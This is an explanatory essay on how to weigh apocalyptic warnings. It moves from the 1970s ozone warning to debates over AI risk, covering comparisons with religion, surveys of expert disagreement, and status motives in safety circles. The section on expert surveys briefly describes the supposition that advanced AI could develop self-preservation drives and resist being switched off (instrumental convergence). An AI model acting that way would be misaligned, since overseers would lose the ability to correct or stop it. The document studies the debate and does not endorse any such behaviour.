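In 1973 Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, began to study what happened to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs seemed ideal because they are not poisonous or flammable and react with almost nothing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Warning* (1988), this stability led the chemists to suspect a problem. If nothing near the ground breaks CFCs down, they must slowly drift into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom reacts with ozone to form chlorine oxide, then breaks free and reacts with more ozone. One atom can destroy as many as 100,000 molecules in the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light.

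At first the two men thought they had made a huge mistake. When Rowland's wife asked him one night how work was going, he said, "It just means, I think, the end of the world." They published in 1974, and Rowland warned the press that 10 percent of the ozone layer could disappear within fifty years. Studies at the time suggested that losing 5 percent would cause another 8,000 cases of skin cancer a year in the United States.

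A skeptic could have found a status motive in Rowland's warnings. He had no background in atmospheric chemistry, and he spent years telling reporters, state legislatures and Congress about the danger. Critics at hearings suggested that he was seeking publicity. He was elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1978. He shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1995 (Bonolis, *Prof. Dr. F. Sherwood Rowland*). But because of his campaign, government and industry panels rarely invited him after 1978, and some professional meetings withdrew their invitations.

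In 1988 Kevin Fay, who lobbied for the companies that made and used CFCs, was still questioning Rowland's judgment, asking, "When you have been an advocate, does that color your scientific judgment?" It was a reasonable question about how far to trust Rowland's word, but his advocacy did not affect how chlorine behaves. That March, a NASA report had shown that ozone over the United States fell by 2.3 per cent between 1969 and 1987, and by as much as 6.2 per cent in winter. The worst losses were over Antarctica, where nobody had forecast a hole.

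Nobody can check whether a tenth of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2024, because governments acted on the warning. In 1987 they adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFC use that every country has since ratified. Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* reports that under current policies the ozone layer should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the hole in 2025 was small and short-lived. Someone who looked only at skin cancer figures might conclude that Rowland exaggerated.

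### Motives for denying a danger

The people who dismissed Rowland had motives too. CFCs supported an industry worth $28 billion a year. In 1975 DuPont, the largest manufacturer, ran a full-page advertisement asking for more facts before a valuable industry was "hypothesized out of existence", and a senior DuPont official called the ozone research "pure science fiction". Both quotations appear in *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*, a tribute to Rowland from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. The president of an aerosol company suggested that the KGB was behind the criticism of CFCs.

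DuPont would probably have called CFCs safe in 1975 whether they were or not, so its assurances were weak evidence. By the same reasoning, its 1988 promise to stop making them was strong evidence of danger because it went against the company's interest, though it would be weaker evidence if DuPont expected to profit from selling substitutes.

People also have motives other than money for denying a danger. A sceptic can enjoy being the calm one among people he considers hysterical, just as Ruth enjoys being the only one on the train who understands. He may belong to a profession or political party that looks down on alarmists, and he would lose status by joining them. Many people prefer not to think about frightening things. Kahane notes that debunking arguments can apply to both sides of a dispute. When they do, listeners should give less weight to both sides' opinions and look at the direct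 evidence.

### Signs that distinguish better warnings

A feature of a warning helps to identify true warnings only if they have it more often than false ones do. Several features that attract attention fail this test. People mocked both Rowland, whose warning was true, and Dorothy Martin, whose warning was false. Harold Camping's followers were sincere enough to turn down $500, but his prediction was also false. Apocalyptic language is a poor guide too, since Rowland used it at home about a real problem.

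Asking about a forecaster's motive is less useful than asking whether the forecaster explains, step by step, how the disaster would happen, so that anyone can look for a weak step. It also helps to ask whether the forecast implies something people can check before the disaster, and how the forecaster responds when a check contradicts it.

| Warning | How it would happen | What people could check early | Response to an error or doubt |
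|---|---|---|---|
| Martin's flood | Messages that only she received | Saucers would come the day before, but none did | She announced that the flood had been cancelled |
| Ehrlich's famines | Population would outgrow the food supply | Harvests grew faster than population | He said his warnings had helped |
| Peak oil | Production from finite fields must peak | American conventional output peaked on time, but shale later raised production to a record | One in ten surveyed believers reconsidered |
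| Ozone loss | CFCs would release chlorine, which destroys ozone | Balloon instruments found chlorine oxide high in the atmosphere in 1976 | The chemists first looked for their own mistake |

An explanation of how a disaster would happen is not enough to make a prediction reliable. Ehrlich and the peak oil forecasters had explanations, but they left out how farmers and oil companies would respond to shortages and high prices. Rowland and Molina's explanation had no such gap, because the chemistry of chlorine doesn't depend on prices. People could still decide to stop making CFCs, but only if they believed the warning.

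A change of mind can also be a misleading sign, because a forecaster can move the date whenever it passes without admitting that anything was wrong with his method. Miller's open admission that he was wrong is a better sign. Saying beforehand what would prove the forecaster wrong is better still, as Ehrlich did when he accepted Simon's bet on metals.

A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions is less helpful for judging his forecasts of very rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, but the other never gives a figure below 1 per cent, so he greatly exaggerates the chance of a one-in-a-million disaster. Under one common scoring rule, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before the more accurate one had a 95 per cent chance of getting the better score. Someone who has been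 right about elections may therefore be badly wrong about extinction, and we could not tell from his record. The best available test of such a forecast is to have people who don't share the forecaster's loyalties check each step of his explanation.

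## Who says the AI debate is an apocalyptic faith, and what are the replies?

People who argue about AI often dismiss one another's predictions as religion. Scholars of religion made the comparison in the 2000s, mainly about writers who promised that machines would soon make people immortal. Critics have since applied it to people who fear that AI will kill everyone.

### Heaven in a computer

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote popular books predicting that computers would soon far surpass human intelligence, and that people would copy their minds into machines and live for ever. Many writers call the moment when machines overtake people the *singularity*. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, compared such books with early Jewish and Christian apocalypses and found that both groups of writers feel alienated in the present world, look forward to a heavenly new one,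 and expect to enter it in purified bodies.

Some of the parallels are close. Early Christians hoped for glorified bodies, and Moravec hoped for robot bodies and eventually no body at all, because a mind in cyberspace wouldn't need one. He and Kurzweil also thought that future machines could bring back the dead by simulating them in enough detail. In their books, evolution takes the place of God and guarantees the outcome. Nearly all these authors rejected the God of the Bible, but *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) argues that the theme of salvation gave their books "cultural authority".

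His book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) adds that the promises attracted public and private money for research. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in favour of a nanotechnology bill that became law in 2003, and Geraci credits him and other advocates with doubling federal spending in that field. When Kurzweil helped found Singularity University on a NASA site in California, partly with Google's money, more than 1,200 people applied for the first 40 places.

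This shows that the promises brought rewards, but not that anyone made them for that reason. Kurzweil was already well known for inventing reading machines for the blind and music synthesizers. Moravec left his university to design warehouse robots. When Geraci wrote to him, he replied that he was too busy making the future happen to talk about it, which suggests that he wasn't mainly looking for an audience.

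Geraci told AP (2025) that twenty years earlier the fantasy, "true or not", hadn't generated much money. Now, he said, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has a financial incentive to say that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, is close. Money is an alternative to status as a motive here, as it was for the consultants who sold repairs for the year 2000 bug.

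Some believers accept the comparison with religion. When AP asked Kurzweil whether AI was his religion, he eventually said yes. Prisco (2010), in *Book Review*, wrote as a transhumanist, someone who wants people to overcome the limits of their bodies and minds through technology. He had thought of transhumanism as a powerful new religion since the late 1990s, but kept quiet because he expected the other members of his mailing list to throw him out for saying so. He objected to Geraci's claim that transhumanists despise the body, because he considered his own body a good machine that engineers could improve. If he is typical, the belief doesn't require the alienation that Geraci found in Moravec.

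In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci also used the parallel to cast doubt on the prediction. He wrote that no apocalyptic vision had yet come true, so people had little reason to believe the latest one. But he granted that Kurzweil, unlike a prophet relying on a dream, could point to measured progress in computing. His other objections were that exponential growth cannot last and that Kurzweil's team at Google was then working on suggested email replies, which are very far from godlike machines.

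AI systems have since gone far beyond suggesting replies, but nobody has copied a human mind into a computer. The religious parallel applied equally to both predictions, so nobody could have used it to tell which would prove more accurate.

### Hope and despair as anxiety

To study how people express such beliefs, the anthropologist Beth Singler attended a two-day transhumanist conference in Britain and read discussions on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that if anyone builds an AI far more intelligent than people, everyone will die. Singler described the mood at the conference as existential hope and in some of the online discussions as existential despair, and thought anxiety lay behind both. One conference speaker told an audience of young academics that they should be ending suffering now, not just writing articles about it.

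Her main example of despair is the thought experiment Roko's Basilisk. In 2010 a LessWrong member called Roko argued that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who knew it was possible but didn't help create it. Yudkowsky banned the subject, saying the post had caused some readers psychological damage. Others suspected a scheme to frighten readers into donating to AI research. The ban is evidence against this, because a fundraiser would have wanted the threat to spread, although the ban eventually made it famous.

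The Basilisk closely resembles hell, as some members of the forum noticed. But it is a poor guide to why people fear AI, because they usually worry about a machine that pursues its own goal regardless of what happens to humans, not one that wants to punish them.

If Singler is right that anxiety leads people to these beliefs, then anxiety is an alternative to self-image, status and group identity as a motive. But the anxiety may result from the belief. A woman who has concluded that AI will probably kill her children will be anxious whether or not she is right. Singler was more interested in what these stories reveal about people's moral concerns than in whether the predictions would come true, so her work doesn't help to estimate the danger.

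### One secular religion?

In 2023 the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL. The first four, transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism, aim to transform humanity through technology. The others are rationalism, here meaning the community around LessWrong; effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good; and longtermism, which makes the distant future a moral priority. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* sets out Torres and Gebru's argument and the objections to it.

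Torres considers the whole bundle a "secular religion". It promises immortality, an end to suffering and, because its followers want to colonise space, "a heaven in the literal heavens". On this view, people who want to stop AI and people who want to speed it up share the same ultimate hope and disagree mainly about whether the world is ready for superintelligence.

The personal connections are better evidence for this than the parallels with heaven. Altman has said that Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI and was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Former OpenAI researchers, many of whom had ties to effective altruism, founded its rival Anthropic with money from backers in the same movement. A few small communities greatly influenced the leading AI companies. That doesn't show that everyone in them wanted salvation, since people can also pass on an argument because they find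 it convincing.

Torres speaks partly from experience, having grown up as an evangelical Christian, lost their faith and taken up transhumanism, which filled "a religion-shaped hole". Their account is first-hand evidence that a belief about technology can replace a religion for at least one person. But Torres now calls themself an "ardent apostate", and people who leave a movement may reinterpret their past, as converts do.

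Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, objects that the grouping hides a large disagreement about what will happen. According to Brennan, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many people who work on AI safety think it could kill everyone, or make people immortal and build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy. Someone with Andreessen's expectations has little reason to want AI stopped, whatever he hopes for in the long run.

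Torres also says that transhumanists such as Yudkowsky favour human extinction. Brennan replies that Yudkowsky is one of the most "anti-death people" they have ever met. Torres and Brennan disagree about personal identity. Brennan thinks a computer copy with Brennan's memories and personality could still be Brennan, so a future full of such copies need not mean that humanity has died out, whereas Torres thinks it would.

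Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, calls the TESCREAL account "highly polemical" and says it leaves out strands of AI's history that don't fit. Geraci's visit to Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute supports Lazar on the second point. Many people there told Geraci they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims, even though Moravec had worked there. Torres answers that there is good reason to be upset about a movement so powerful and, in Torres's view, often racist. Torres also says that more and more people are using the term, though that doesn't show it is accurate.

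Brennan concedes that the rival camps resemble each other, remarking that Lutherans most hate "a different kind of Lutheran". The TESCREAL account may therefore explain why they quarrel so bitterly. It explains less well why one camp wants a ban and another wants no rules, since both supposedly hold the same faith.

Calling the belief a religion does not imply that AI is safe. Torres, the best-known advocate of the "secular religion" thesis, has an apocalyptic narrative of their own, since they think that even in the best outcome of the race to build AGI, humans are pushed aside and eliminated.

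### Executives as prophets

Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *Prophetic memory*, argue that leading figures in AI re-enact the role of the biblical prophets, usually without knowing it. Like the prophets, Altman, Yudkowsky, Elon Musk, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the historian Yuval Noah Harari describe what they see coming, warn of doom, offer hope and tell people what to do. Harari's warning that AI might extinguish "the light of consciousness itself" reminds the three scholars of Jeremiah, who saw the heavens without light.

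They think the mixture of doom and hope helps the industry because it seems to attract investment rather than deter it. Musk was investing heavily in AI when he said it might destroy civilisation. In May 2023 Altman signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and his company went on building AI.

The comparison with prophets is too loose to test. In 2022 Altman told an interviewer that "we'll see" better language models in the coming years, and that they would seriously challenge Google's search engine. Lagerkvist and her colleagues connect "we'll see" with the Hebrew words for a prophet that mean "seer". They admit the phrase sounds commonplace, but say it matters who uses it. Harari denies being a prophet, and they point out that the prophet Amos denied it too. If claiming the role and refusing it are both treated as prophetic, nothing a famous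 forecaster could say would count against the comparison.

They also found some of their material by searching for articles that combined AI with terms such as "apocalypse" and "doomsday". This method is reasonable for studying a style of speech, and they don't claim to have covered everything, but it can't show how often AI leaders talk this way.

In the same interview, Altman predicted that AI would add to human scientific knowledge, and said this would surprise the experts. AI systems have since produced new mathematical proofs, so he was right. Lagerkvist and her colleagues list accurate prediction among the biblical tests of a true prophet, and conclude that only events will show which AI prophets are true.

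A Religion News Service commentary quotes the science writer Adam Becker's stronger claim that people who predict destruction by superintelligence "serve the same interests" as those who expect it to solve every problem. Frightening talk may make a product sound powerful. But Becker's claim is about the effect of the warnings, not the motive for them, and he accepts that some of the people giving them are sincere. If Yudkowsky's warnings have drawn money into AI, they have done the opposite of what he wanted.

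### The attack of April 2026

The charge of apocalyptic religion became a political weapon after an attack on Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. The federal complaint, summarised in HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman’s Home* (2026), alleges that on 10 April a 20-year-old man travelled from Texas to kill Altman, threw a Molotov cocktail at his home, fled, and then threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. According to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026), court documents say the suspect had written about the danger of AI and "our impending extinction".

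State prosecutors charged the man accused of attacking Sam Altman with attempted murder and attempted arson, among other offences. Bloomberg's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reports that his lawyers said he was having "an acute mental health crisis" and called the case "a property crime at best".

On the day of the attack, Andreessen posted that people who preach an "apocalypse cult" are morally and legally responsible when their followers turn violent. He added a photograph of the murderer Charles Manson. Religion News Service reports that people who work on AI safety overwhelmingly condemned the attack. Yudkowsky insisted that "only law can prevent extinction" and put some of the blame on the accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster.

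In his post, Andreessen treats responsibility as if it depended on what kind of belief people hold. Whether speakers share the blame for an attack depends much more on what they urged and could have foreseen than on whether their predictions sound apocalyptic. The charges don't establish what caused the attack either, since the defence offers mental illness as an explanation. Even if fear of AI was the whole cause, we could not infer from that how dangerous AI is.

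People on other sides of the debate also describe their opponents in religious terms. Max Tegmark, a physicist who helped organise a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training, told AP that some companies were engaged in a "pseudoreligious pursuit to try to build an alternative God". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said on a podcast while promoting his own company's AI that people who talk of building "one true AI" seem to think they are creating God. Tegmark and Andreessen want nearly opposite policies, so an outsider can't choose between them by asking whose opponents sound more religious.

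### Yudkowsky on cults and the rapture

Yudkowsky had considered the charge long before the attack, in his 2007 essay *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult*. He wrote that any group with a cause, good or bad, tends to become cultish, much as differences in temperature tend to even out unless something maintains them, so its members have to keep resisting it. This concedes a good deal to his critics, since it means that being right about AI would not protect his own followers from becoming cultish. It also implies that cultish behaviour is a poor test of whether a cause is right.

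In another essay from the same month, *Cultish Countercultishness*, he suspected that many people who nervously ask whether a group is a cult are less afraid of being wrong than of "lonely dissent", or holding an unusual opinion alone. This may be true of some critics, but it explains their opinion by a social motive, as critics do when they say his followers want to feel chosen. Both explanations are equally poor evidence about AI.

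In 2008, the journalist John Horgan called the singularity a religious vision rather than a scientific one, comparing it to the rapture and repeating a novelist's joke about "the rapture for nerds". He put a similar criticism to Yudkowsky in a 2016 interview. Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was "trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people" and that this never works.

He was right that nobody can predict a machine's behavior by studying the people who worry about it, but their loyalties do affect how much others should trust what they say.

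Yudkowsky's forecast also differs from the rapture in its content. Evangelicals who believe in the rapture expect God to rescue the faithful on a day that no human decision can prevent. Yudkowsky expects nobody to be rescued if people build the machine, but he thinks they can still decide not to. This makes his forecast avertive, like the peace campaign that grew out of Creative Initiative.

In 2000, before he came to expect disaster, Yudkowsky wrote that the singularity was a good thing and that people should help bring it about. Torres could cite this as evidence that his early hope and later pessimism are two versions of one faith. Yudkowsky's defenders could answer that someone who wanted a comforting story would not publicly give up a belief in his own salvation and come to expect his own death. The change is hard to explain by a desire for salvation, though it could still fit a desire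 to be the one who sees what others miss.

### The same story for different reasons

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, divides millenarian stories into six stages and finds each of them in talk about AI. Thelot goes further than most critics by drawing a conclusion about policy from this story structure.

| Stage | In talk about AI, according to Thelot |
|---|---|
| A corrupt present | Human bodies and minds are imperfect |
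| Prophecy | AI will free people from them |
| Tribulation | People lose their jobs and society is upended |
| Threat to survival | A superintelligence may not share human values |
| Intervention | A researcher or technologist makes it safe |
| Utopia | Abundance, space travel and life in a digital world |

Thelot concludes from the resemblance that the warnings should matter less to policymakers and are interesting mainly for the old, buried fears they reveal.

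The ozone warning shows what is wrong with this inference. It was true, and it fits the first five stages of Thelot's template: industry had released CFCs into the air, two chemists predicted disaster, people faced more skin cancer, a layer of gas that protects life was at risk, and governments intervened with a treaty. Thelot even counts scientists diverting an asteroid as a secular form of divine intervention. Almost any serious danger that people might avert will fit the template, so a government that ignored every warning that fits would ignore the ones most worth acting on.

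Two people can also expect the same disaster for different reasons. Ruth, the bookkeeper, expects fire to destroy the cities because her congregation teaches it, while the man beside her on the train might expect the same fire because he inspects electrical wiring for a living. A critic needs evidence beyond the resemblance to show that a belief about AI comes from religion.

Geraci offered some evidence by comparing the West with Japan, where Christianity has had much less influence. He found that Japanese writing about robots didn't share the Western plan of escaping the body. The roboticist Minoru Asada said that Japanese people tend to see a machine as "a friend or partner", and Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed their first robots. We would expect this difference if a Christian past had shaped Western hopes. But Japan's government and companies also worked hard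 to make robots popular, so religion was not the only difference. Geraci's comparison also concerns the hope of living for ever in a machine, so we can learn little from it about the fear that a machine will kill everyone.

The stories of hope and fear also differ in who would gain status if they came true. Thelot complains that only people who can afford the technology will enter the digital heaven, which would make them a chosen few. In Yudkowsky's forecast, the people who gave the warning die with everyone else. They can still feel important while trying to prevent this, but they can expect no place of honour if they are right. Thelot's template also makes the technologist the saviour, whereas Yudkowsky puts his hope in the law.

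### Promises of abundance

Company leaders and investors have made promises as sweeping as the warnings. Lagerkvist and colleagues quote Andreessen's argument that AI will save the world and that people have a moral obligation to their children to build it. They also quote Altman, who wrote in a 2022 post that the next hundred years would bring more technological progress than all the time since people first controlled fire. "We can cure all human diseases," he wrote. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described a future in which AI defeats most diseases and lifts billions of people out of poverty. Kurzweil expects people to multiply their intelligence a millionfold by 2045.

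Effective accelerationism, a movement for rapid and unregulated AI development, began partly as mockery of effective altruism's caution. According to one of its early websites, the movement had "no affinity for biological humans". Its supporters say the real threat to existence is failing to accelerate.

Many of these are messianic narratives, though some fit the description better than others. Altman's covers a century, and Amodei presents his as what could happen "if everything goes right". If Brennan is right about what Andreessen expects, Andreessen's language is more messianic than his forecast.

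The promises also give the people who make them a flattering role. Altman's company is trying to build the technology that is supposed to save everyone, and it sells access to early versions. Anyone who rejects Yudkowsky's warning because it brings him attention should be at least as suspicious of Altman's promises, which bring his company customers and investors. AI may still cure diseases, and may still be dangerous, whatever the motives of the people who say so. But a chief executive would probably promise abundance whether or not it was coming, so his promise is weak evidence that it is.

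The same executive's warning of extinction would be stronger evidence if it went against his interests. DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs was good evidence for that reason, but the case of AI is less clear. An executive who warns of extinction may invite regulation, but he also tells investors that his product is extremely powerful, and if he signs a statement without slowing down, he has given up very little.

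A more useful test is whether someone making a promise explains how the good result will come about and what people should see along the way. Researchers can check Amodei's hopes disease by disease, but nobody could say what would count against Altman's claim that "we can build new realities". Altman was more specific in 2016, when he said he saw no reason to doubt that hardware capable of replicating his brain would exist in about thirteen years. To check that in 2029, people would first have to agree on how much computing a brain does.

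## What evidence is there on status and identity among people who argue about AI?

The computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun disagree about the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. Yampolskiy puts it at 99 per cent and LeCun at effectively zero. An outsider may suspect that evidence can't explain so wide a gap, and that Yampolskiy enjoys the role of prophet or LeCun enjoys being the calm one. A few researchers have studied what divides such people, but hardly any asked about status.

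### The reasons people give

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed what guests said about AI on nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews. They used language models to break each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, and then to look for premises on which optimists and pessimists contradicted each other. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 sampled arguments without reservation.

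About 40 per cent of the basic disagreements on human survival concerned what causes what, 26 per cent concerned what will happen, and only 11 per cent concerned what is good or bad. LeCun and Yampolskiy both think extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

Only one speaker raised status anxiety, arguing that prominent men in science are used to being the smartest people around, that a cleverer machine threatens this, and that talk of extinction reflects their anxiety. The speaker was describing a fear of losing rank to a machine, not a wish to gain rank by prophesying. In one other argument, the fear of AI was compared to a new religion. Six pessimists also explained their opponents' psychology, arguing that complacency and denial were delaying work on safety,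 partly because researchers avoid unsettling thoughts.

These counts measure how rarely guests use status as an argument, so they can't show how many guests want it. Someone who expects the end of the world because it makes him important is unlikely to say so to an interviewer. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why the speakers argue as they do. Guests may also be kinder to opponents during three hours with a courteous host than they would be online.

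People who work on AI are harsher about one another in print. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects the charges that two camps make against each other. One camp works mainly on present harms, such as biased decisions about jobs or credit, and the other on the danger that people will lose control of future AI. Critics in the first camp say elites worry about extinction because AI is unlikely to hurt them unless it hurts everyone. They also complain that the second camp has dismissed their concerns as mere arguments about status.

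These are accusations, and nobody has measured the motives behind them. Bristow and colleagues think both portraits are stereotypes, and that a basic difference between the camps is how likely they think uncontrollable AI is. That difference alone could produce the accusations. Someone who thinks a danger is almost impossible will look for another reason why intelligent people keep warning about it, and status is an obvious one.

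### What experts have read

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience of machine learning and found two clusters of opinion. People in one cluster saw AI as a tool that its makers can always switch off, while those in the other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, including self-preservation.

The least worried people also knew least about AI safety. Among all respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The most worried passengers on Ruth's train would probably also know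 the most about her congregation's teachings, but that would not show that the teachings were true.

Opinions also differed by occupation. Respondents rated the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. These answers fit the respondents' jobs, because a safety researcher's work matters more if the danger is real, and an engineer can enjoy the work more if it isn't. But people also choose jobs that fit their beliefs, and the sample was small. Only about a tenth of the 1,090 people Field invited took part, and about ten of the participants were safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship in Cambridge.

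### Eight weeks of argument

A long discussion should bring the two sides together if they disagree only because they haven't heard each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes such a discussion, held in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. Over eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued online, and each side learned to summarise the other's case well.

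| Median forecast | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (before the debate) | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same (after the debate) | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

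The two groups had similar expectations of how capable machines would become, but their views on the danger barely converged. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

One of the most informative things both groups could learn was whether their own peers would change their minds. Giving weight to peers in this way might be a sign of loyalty, but it is also sensible, since someone who disagrees with their own group is worth listening to.

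One reader of the results argued that the concerned group had more reason to be biased. If they are right, they may be among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by raising his estimate from 0.1 per cent to 2 per cent. This self-image motive is plausible, but sceptics can have such motives too, and nobody measured how much either group cared about its image.

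The Forecasting Research Institute's recruitment method is a more definite problem. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other people in effective altruism suggested the concerned experts. The organisers then deliberately chose people who strongly disagreed with them, so the gap between the groups doesn't show how far experts in general disagree. The institute itself raised the possibility that motives unrelated to evidence had kept the groups' views apart, and called for research on social and personality factors.

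*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an anonymous poll of 89 people at Harvard, whose average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 per cent before the event to 56.9 per cent after it. They were already far more worried than the superforecasters when they arrived, and a willing audience is easier to sway. The poll can't show whether the arguments or the mood of the room changed their estimates, or whether the change lasted a week.

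### Standing and belonging in safety circles

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, seem to misjudge one another. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed roughly 125 of them, nearly all recruited through the forum LessWrong. Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought their colleagues generally did. They also greatly overestimated how much their colleagues valued high intelligence compared with qualities such as hard work.

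A researcher who wrongly thinks that everyone else expects AGI soon may keep his doubts to himself and so mislead the others, as members of Heaven's Gate may have done. But Berg and colleagues did not ask whether anybody kept quiet, and people can misjudge their colleagues' views just because those with the most dramatic forecasts write the most.

Rank and concern about AI risk seem to go together in effective altruism. A researcher commenting on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* presented data from a large survey of the movement, in which the most involved members gave AI risk a higher priority than the least involved did. The most involved included people who led a local group or worked for one of the movement's organisations. Members may adopt the opinions that lead to such jobs, but the result would be the same if people already convinced about AI worked hardest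 for the movement and the unconvinced drifted away. Among dissatisfied members, 16 per cent complained of too much attention to AI and similar risks.

*The Seeker's Game* gives first-hand accounts from Berkeley, California, where many AI safety workers live. It draws on formal interviews with fewer than ten people in February 2023 and conversations with about thirty others, and it uses invented names. One graduate, "Romeo", felt in his first week that he was finally coming home, because the people around him took the possible end of the world seriously. Members of Creative Initiative had also described joining as coming home.

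"Fang" found it hard to ask whether effective altruism was doing harm. Most of his friends and colleagues belonged to the movement, and he feared they would lose interest in him if he left. He disliked this in himself and was trying to make friends elsewhere. "Brutus" competed with his friends for jobs and funding. He wanted to do good research but worried that he was drifting towards building his prestige instead.

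The pressure did not always favour people who predict disaster. "Othello" suspected that a friend's work at an AI company might end civilisation, but found it too awkward to tell him. Another man, "William", rejected the transhumanist future that others in Berkeley seemed to take for granted. He kept quiet partly because he didn't want to distract people from dangers that he, too, considered urgent. His impression that others took this future for granted gives some support to critics who see a shared faith behind the debate.

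*The Seeker's Game* includes some of these stories because they were surprising, fills some gaps with guesses that the interviewees could correct, and does not establish how typical the stories were. When the interviewees were asked months later whether they still agreed with their accounts, William felt more strongly about his. "Ulysses", who had overheard influential members discussing tricks for gaining status at a party, no longer thought the incident was representative. The interviews are good evidence that some people censored themselves, but they can't show how many did or whether anyone believed in the danger because of it.

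*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, by an outspoken critic, goes further and describes the people who keep predicting AGI as insular and intolerant of even gentle criticism. It calls their talk "way too millennialist". Neither the critic nor Romeo is neutral, and someone a community has annoyed will probably describe it less kindly than Romeo would.

### Rewards and costs

The largest financial rewards go to people who build AI. In June 2025 Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed his account. Safety researchers at the leading companies also receive high salaries and often own shares, so people can grow rich from AI while warning about it.

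People outside the AI companies have gained influence by warning about AI. In 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI may kill nearly everyone. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, became a bestseller that September. Sceptics can attract money too. LeCun left Meta to start a company based on his view that today's language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence, and in March 2026 the company announced that it had raised about $1 billion.

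People on each side have also faced danger or given something up. Someone threw a firebomb at Altman's home. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. He expected to lose shares that made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth, although OpenAI later dropped the condition. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safety team at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter saying that the world was in peril, and said he hoped to study poetry.

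Some people lost their jobs against their will. Timnit Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the harms of language models. She said Google had forced her out, while Google said she had resigned. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 for sharing a document with outsiders. He said the real reason was that he had warned the board about poor security. He then wrote a widely read essay predicting AGI by about 2027, and by 2025 he was managing an investment fund of more than $1.5 billion.

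Kokotajlo's refusal to sign, like the sacrifices of Harold Camping's followers, is good evidence that he was sincere but not that he was right. A sacrifice can also bring respect afterwards, and Kokotajlo became better known for refusing than he had been as an employee. But he could hardly have counted on that when he expected to lose most of what he owned.

### When the dates came under strain

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo published with Scott Alexander and three others in April 2025, describes month by month how companies might automate AI research during 2027 and build superintelligence soon afterwards. The title suggests more certainty than Kokotajlo had. He thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but at the time he also saw an even chance that it would take until 2028 or later. When a reader wondered whether the group had picked an early date to frighten people, one of the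 authors replied that he had honestly believed the date.

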